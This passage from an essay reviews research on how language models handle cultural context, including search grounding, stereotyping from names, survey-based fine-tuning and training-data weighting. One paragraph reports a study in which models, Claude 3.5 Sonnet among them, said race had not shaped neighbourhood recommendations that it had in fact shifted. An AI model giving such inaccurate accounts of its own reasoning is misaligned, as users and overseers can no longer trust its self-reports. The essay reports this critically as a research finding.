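A web search can supply facts that the model lacks. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) connected Gemini 1.5 Flash to Google's search engine and gave it multiple-choice questions from BLEnD. Its score on Ethiopia rose from 60% to 74%. For example, the model had named Real Madrid as the most popular sports team in Ethiopia without search, but with it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club.

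Connecting Gemini to search also made it more likely to stereotype. One test asked for the likely nationality of a person described as "a fighter", and the only right answer was that one can't tell. Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it.

The researchers also had nine people from each of ten countries rate how culturally informed Gemini's stories about their country were. The ratings did not differ significantly between stories written with and without search, partly because Gemini sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story. But knowing facts about a place is also different from writing like someone who lives there, and writing like a local matters more for questions about how a room feels.

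Web search may help least with questions about the places where it is most needed. *MSQA* (2026) reports limited and uneven improvements from web search across cultures. Local facts are often on sites that search engines index poorly, and even when a search finds them, the model may not apply them to the question.

A search doesn't give the model information about the user either, which may be why it didn't make the answers in *WildSEEK* less American. Arora and colleagues gave their models a line of background about each of the four options, but not the user's location, and the choices hardly changed. If the model is told that the user is in Singapore, it can easily find the official advice on bedroom temperature, but good data on how warm people there like their bedrooms is much scarcer. The outdoor temperature may be the most useful thing to look up, because the model can use it in the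 adaptive comfort formula, at least for rooms without air-conditioning.

### When a guess becomes a stereotype

The main objection to adapting answers is that the model may have to guess who the user is. A name or a way of speaking is only a rough clue to where someone lives, and an even rougher one to what they like. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that a user's first name alone changed models' suggestions about food, clothing and rituals, most strongly for Korean, Russian and Indian names.

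How much a model stereotypes may depend on which cue conveys a person's identity. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of conveying the same identity to seven models. The results mostly agreed, but they differed enough to change some conclusions about bias, so a test that uses only names can't establish how models treat a group.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied more serious recommendations. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities and on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race and asked the model to keep it in mind, while others only hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something associated with a group. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

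Stating a race had the largest effect, as one would expect from a request to consider it. But hints about race also moved the recommendations towards places with more people of the user's apparent race, particularly when the user mentioned something associated with that group. Dialect alone had little effect.

When Kantharuban and colleagues asked models whether race had influenced their recommendations, the models often answered that it hadn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave this answer to Black users after recommending neighbourhoods that were on average 17% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no clue to race. A model's later account of its assumptions is therefore poor evidence of what shaped its answer, which is a reason to have it state them first, so that the user can check the recommendation against them.

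Ignoring identity also has a drawback. When a request contained no clue to the user's race, the recommended universities were on average 76 to 84% white, depending on the model. White users got much the same list if they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get a list that reflected it. This is partly because white people are the largest group in the United States, but it shows how a default that seems neutral can already be adapted to the majority.

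### When the user says what she prefers

Even correct knowledge about someone's country can mislead a model if the model gives it more weight than what she has said about herself. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a person's preference conflicts with a local custom. In one, a dinner guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, although guests there usually wait for the host. The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

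Mistral 7B almost always chose the custom over the preference, and small Qwen and DeepSeek models usually did. Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4 mini. The models generally allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East. They allowed preferences least often when the reason was comfort, habit or convenience, and more often when it was health, diet or identity.

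This result is a little worrying for the user in Singapore who says she sleeps best at 20 °C, because her wish for a cooler bedroom is a preference about comfort. But most of the study's scenarios involve manners, where ignoring a custom might offend someone and following it can be considerate. The study didn't test cases like bedroom temperature, where a person's choice offends nobody else.

Borah and colleagues also put some of the scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country, which suggests that national norms seem more settled to outsiders. The models barely captured this disagreement. The best, GPT-5.4 mini, had a correlation of only .24 with how divided people were on each scenario.

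These findings don't make it safer to assume that every user belongs to the majority group. Suppose 100 people with Korean names ask a question in English, and 60 of them live in South Korea and 40 in the United States. A model that guesses from the name will be wrong about where 40 of them live, while one that assumes everyone is American will be wrong about 60. Guessing from the name is right more often, but it treats the 40 who live in the United States as foreigners there.

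The model can avoid that trade for the bedroom, because comfort depends much more on the climate someone lives in than on where her name comes from. If she has mentioned a city, it is a far better clue than her name. If she hasn't, the model could state its assumption or give a range by outdoor temperature, so that all 100 people can find an answer that fits. Anyone who says she likes her room at 20 °C should get advice for 20 °C.

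## What can be changed in the data and the training?

A prompt changes one answer at a time, but developers can change the default answers because they choose the training text and the examples and ratings used in post-training. Most published attempts to do this use small open models and test facts or values, so any conclusions about taste and warmth are inferences.

### Asking people about their own dishes

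Volunteers can supply material that web crawlers miss, as they did for World Wide Dishes, a collection of 765 dishes. Magomere and colleagues built a web form that works on a slow 2G phone connection. Volunteers shared it through WhatsApp groups, social media and the mailing lists of communities such as Masakhane, which works on African-language data. In April and May 2024, 201 people described dishes from 106 countries, and about 62% of them used a phone.

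On the form, contributors give a dish's local name, origin and ingredients, and say when people eat it and with which utensils. The researchers merged duplicates they recognised and asked experts to fill gaps. They did not check whether contributors were qualified to describe a country's food, because they regarded people as experts on their own cultures. That suits a project meant to find out which dishes exist, but one person's mistake can stay in the data. *BLEnD*, by comparison, had at least five people per country answer each question.

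Of the 765 dishes gathered with this method, 462 were missing from World Cuisines, a collection of 2,414 dishes built from Wikipedia. Some of these may just be spelled differently there, because the comparison matched names. World Cuisines has ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which covers many countries, while Nigerian volunteers submitted three distinct pottages.

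Recruiting through social networks also creates an imbalance. The collection has 88 dishes from Nigeria, 8 from China and 4 from Singapore, which probably reflects whom the researchers and their contacts knew. The form also has no field for how a dish tastes, so a model trained on these entries could learn what Singaporeans eat for breakfast but not whether they find it mild.

A developer can also train a model on large amounts of text from one region, as the makers of SeaLLMs did for South-East Asian languages. That doesn't guarantee better local answers. *CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested several models of similar size on BLEnD's questions in local languages. On the Indonesian questions, SeaLLMs scored 52%, compared with 59% for Llama 3.1 and 67% for the multilingual model Aya. The models differ in many other ways, so SeaLLMs may still have benefited from its regional text.

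### Daily life on TikTok and Reddit

Social media should be a better source of everyday experience than an encyclopedia. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) turned comments from TikTok and Reddit into *CultureBank*, a collection of about 23,000 short descriptions of how groups of people behave.

For the TikTok half, the researchers collected 720,000 English comments on posts tagged "#culturaldifference" or "#cultureshock". A classifier picked out the comments about culture, and a language model recorded who does what, and where. Software then grouped similar records and dropped any group with fewer than five records. A second model summarised each remaining group, and the researchers removed offensive content.

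Each description has an agreement level, the share of the grouped comments that support it. If four of five comments agree that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays, the level is 0.8. The level is useful for questions about taste. For example, the entry that people in northern Argentina enjoy spicy food has a level of 0.7, so a model could learn that some commenters disagreed. But the level measures agreement among people who chose to comment, and they may not live in Argentina.

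Ordinary experience is scarce in this collection, for two reasons. First, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, people who post about culture shock write about what surprised them, which is another example of reporting bias. Second, the model that extracted the records was instructed to leave out generic statements and behaviour common to many cultures. Someone who finds her bedroom pleasant at 26 °C has no reason to use the hashtag, and if she did, the model might well discard her comment as generic.

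The topic counts fit this concern. Food and dining make up 8% of the TikTok descriptions and 2% of the Reddit ones. Housing and interior design are the topic of 11 TikTok descriptions and 3 Reddit ones. More descriptions like these could teach a model which national habits surprise visitors, but little about how residents feel in their own homes.

Training on CultureBank had mixed results. The researchers first trained Mixtral, an open model, on example texts and then used preference training. This method shows a model pairs of better and worse answers and makes the better ones more likely. On questions based on CultureBank descriptions held back from training, Mixtral's score rose from 66.9 to 67.5 after training on the examples and to 68.7 after preference training.

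CultureBank also tested whether the gain carried over to a task in which Americans and Indians had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The version trained only on examples improved slightly, from 59.9 to 61.5 on the American judgements and from 60.8 to 61.3 on the Indian ones. The version with preference training, which had improved most on CultureBank's own questions, fell to 56.3 and 55.4.

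### Giving scarce text more weight

Developers don't have to use text in the proportions in which they find it. One common method raises each language's amount of text to a power below 1 before calculating its share:

share of training ∝ (amount of text)^α

The shares match the amounts collected if α is 1, and every language gets an equal share if α is 0. The table uses invented amounts, an α of 0.5 (a square root) and a training run of 1,000 billion tokens.

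| Language | Text available (billion tokens) | Share at α = 1 | Share at α = 0.5 | Times the model sees each text at α = 0.5 | Times at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 90% | 70% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Indonesian | 90 | 9% | 22% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Malay | 10 | 1% | 7% | 7.4 | 33 |

With square-root sampling, Malay's share rises sevenfold because the model sees each Malay text about seven times. With equal shares, it would see each one 33 times. Repetition helps a model learn what a text contains, but it learns less from each further pass and becomes more likely to memorise the wording. Repetition also adds no new writers. If 50 people described their bedrooms in Malay, oversampling only gives those 50 more influence.

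Changing how much weight each language gets in the training data also does little for Singaporeans who write and ask questions in English. To help them, a developer would have to give more weight to Singaporean pages within the English text. But many of the easiest ones to identify are news and official pages, which rarely describe how people slept.

Weighting by type of source might help more, since novels and diaries describe sensations that news reports leave out. But developers who choose sources by the usual test scores may exclude such writing. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) cites a Norwegian study in which adding fiction to the training text lowered a model's overall test scores but made its writing more varied and readable.

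### Training on survey answers

Post-training needs far less data, so researchers can aim it at particular groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with survey data. They gave models persona prompts for 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. For each group, each model answered the World Values Survey question "How important is God in your life?" 100 times, on a scale from 1 to 10.

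The researchers compared whole sets of answers and not just averages. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the model's set into the people's. They divided it by 9, the largest possible move:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |share of people answering k or less − share of the model's answers at k or less|

The sum runs over k from 1 to 9. Suppose half of a group answers 1 and the other half 10, while a model always answers 5. To match the group's answers, half of the model's answers would have to move four points and the other half five, so the distance is 4.5 / 9 = 0.5, although the two averages are only half a point apart.

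For each model they trained, Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five groups it matched worst. All five were American for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, and Chinese for Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model. They then trained each model on 1,000 to 1,200 examples of its five groups' most common answers to survey questions about subjects other than religion. Their method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The training examples never included the question about God, so it tested whether the gain carried over to a new topic.

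| Model | Groups | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | Five American groups it was trained on | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| | Other American groups | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| | Slovak groups | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| | Chinese groups | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 4B | Five Chinese groups it was trained on | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | Other Chinese groups | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| | Slovak groups | 0.29 | 0.29 |
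| | American groups | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Bielik improved on all five target groups, by 17% on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as evidence that it learned how those Americans tend to answer in general and applied that to religion. But the side effects they report suggest a simpler explanation, that training pushed Bielik's answers upward for everyone. That would improve its answers for Americans and Slovaks, many of whom are religious, and worsen them for the Chinese groups, most of whose members are not. It would also explain why Bielik got worse on six of the twelve other American groups. Its average distance across all 63 groups rose from about 0.23 to 0.25.

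After training, the five groups that Bielik matched worst were all Chinese and mostly over 65. The study's overall test showed no statistically significant harm to the groups outside the training data, because Slovak gains partly offset Chinese losses. The harm appeared only when the researchers separated the results by country.

Qwen got worse on four of its five target groups. The researchers suspect that its smaller size and earlier post-training are the reasons, but they didn't test either explanation. Because there was only one test question, it is also unclear how either model would do on other subjects.

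The same thing could easily happen with temperature. If a developer trained a model on Singaporean answers and it just learned to recommend warmer rooms, its advice would improve for Singapore but get worse for Leeds. A developer could avoid this by training a separate set of added parameters for each population. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe two earlier projects that did so, CultureLLM for cultures and OpinionGPT for political, regional, age and gender groups. The system then has to select the right set, which is again a problem when a user hasn't mentioned where she lives.

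### Training on cultural facts

*CulFiT* trains a model on critiques of its own answers. A second language model writes questions and reference answers from statements about culture that earlier projects collected from web pages, Wikipedia and social media. The model in training answers the same questions. The second model then splits both answers into single facts, compares them, and writes a critique of what is missing or wrong in the trained model's answer. Feng and colleagues translated these critiques into other languages, which gave them about 45,000 training examples in 24 languages, drawn evenly from more than 100 countries.

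Preference training follows, with a score based on two measures. Precision is the share of facts in the model's answer that match the reference answer, and recall is the share of facts in the reference that the model's answer covers:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reference answer about Malaysian breakfasts contains six facts, and the model gives four, three of which match. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/6, and its score is 0.6. The researchers used only answers that scored below 0.7, because training worked best when the better and worse answers clearly differed.

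The score rewards agreement with a reference answer that a model wrote, not with what Malaysians report. A true detail that isn't in the reference lowers the score. If the source statements describe laksa as exotic and fiery, the model will learn to describe it that way too.

The gains carried over to new questions and, to some extent, to values. Llama 3.1 8B improved on BLEnD in 15 of 16 countries and regions, by 3.4 percentage points on average. It gained 8.8 points on CANDLE500, another test in the study, but BLEnD is a better check because the CANDLE collection also supplied training material. On a 24-question values survey, the distance between the model's answers and people's fell by 23% for Llama and 11% for Qwen 2.5. Scores on general reasoning tests rose slightly, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged other abilities.

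But drawing evenly on countries still left uneven results. Llama's score for Ethiopia rose from 8% to 12%, while its score for the United States rose from 82% to 85%, so the gap barely changed. Its score for Britain rose by about seven points, more than its score for Ethiopia. The questions were in local languages, so the model's poor Amharic may have limited its gain for Ethiopia. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that there was little training data for languages like Amharic.

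### Teaching a model to separate cultures

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate design that adds new components to a model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It trains the model to separate what a text is about from its cultural signals, such as honorifics, idioms and indirectness. Training pulls the internal representations of similar texts from the same cultural group closer together and pushes those from different groups apart. The system combines the signals into a representation of the culture involved, then checks whether its output fits that representation. If not, it revises the output once.

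CALM did well on tests where it had to choose a label. For one of them, people in Singapore and four other English-speaking countries had judged whether the same English posts were hateful. CALM matched the Singaporean judgements 81% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. The language of the posts could not have indicated which country's judgements to match, since every post was in English.

The size of the underlying model matters a lot to CALM's results, although Shen and colleagues credit CALM's design instead. They report that on a test of true and false statements about cultures, CALM scored 77% when built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 81% with 14 billion parameters and 89% with 32 billion. Most of the open models they compared it with on that test, such as Llama 2, are also much older than Qwen3.

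CALM trains a separate final component for each task, so good scores on four tasks don't show that learning one helps with another. Labelling hate speech is also very different from giving advice about a bedroom. And training a model to keep cultures distinct could be a mistake for sensations. Culture has little effect on which simple smells people like, for example, and the model might exaggerate the small differences that exist.

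### Who rates the answers

CulFiT uses an automatic score where many developers use human ratings, which can also be hard to give. When Shi and colleagues asked experts which of two answers showed more cultural awareness, the experts found it hard to decide, partly because they did not belong to the culture in question.

Hiring raters in more countries would help reduce this bias, but only if the developer keeps each rating linked to the rater's location. Suppose 90 raters in cool countries prefer an answer that recommends 20 °C for a bedroom, and 10 in Singapore prefer one that recommends 26 °C. If the developer pools the ratings without their locations, the model learns to recommend 20 °C in Singapore too. Outsiders have little chance of checking how the leading developers handle raters' locations.

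### When every language gets the same answer

Developers also want a model to use what it learned in one language when it answers in another. Someone who asks in Malay about the boiling point of water should benefit from everything the model read in English. But better sharing of knowledge across languages can weaken local answers, a problem that *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) calls cultural erasure.

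The conflict arises because some answers should be the same in every language and others should not. Water boils at the same temperature for everyone at sea level, but the usual colour of a pumpkin depends on the country. Training that makes a model's Japanese answers more like its English ones would improve the first kind of answer but worsen the second.

An average score can hide a loss of accuracy on local questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of universal questions and 50% of local ones correctly, and training changes these figures to 80% and 40%. If the test has equal numbers of each kind, the model's overall score rises from 55% to 60%.

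*CulFiT* made models more consistent across 14 languages. Feng and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is for their questions, because each has the same right answer in every language. But if a model gave the same answer in English, Finnish and Indonesian to "What is a comfortable temperature for a bedroom?", that would be a warning sign of cultural bias.

### Comfort votes instead of posts

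All of these methods depend on someone having written the relevant experience down. Surveys and sensors avoid much of that problem. A thermal comfort researcher asks people how they feel at ordinary moments, so someone who feels neutral counts as much as someone who is too hot. The researcher also records the room's temperature and what the person was wearing, which a blog post about a stuffy bedroom seldom mentions.

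What a model learned from such votes would depend on how the developer turned them into training examples. Suppose 100 people sit in a room at 26 °C, and 40 vote neutral, 30 slightly warm, 20 slightly cool and 10 warm. If the developer trained the model on the most common answer, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did with their survey, it would learn to answer "neutral" every time. Models already give the most common answer too often when they play other people. If each vote were a separate example, the model could learn that 40% of people in that room feel neutral.

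In the one such attempt with taste, the small model trained on *TasteBench*'s ratings made slightly better predictions than Gemini. But *TasteBench*'s tasters were all American, and more panels like that would mainly make a model better at predicting American tastes.

The comfort records have similar gaps. A model trained on the second ASHRAE database would learn how people in Singapore feel in air-conditioned offices, but nothing about how they sleep. Filling that gap would take bedroom thermometers in a few hundred homes, with and without air-conditioning, and a short question to residents each morning. This would produce much less text than developers usually collect, but it would record something residents rarely write about.
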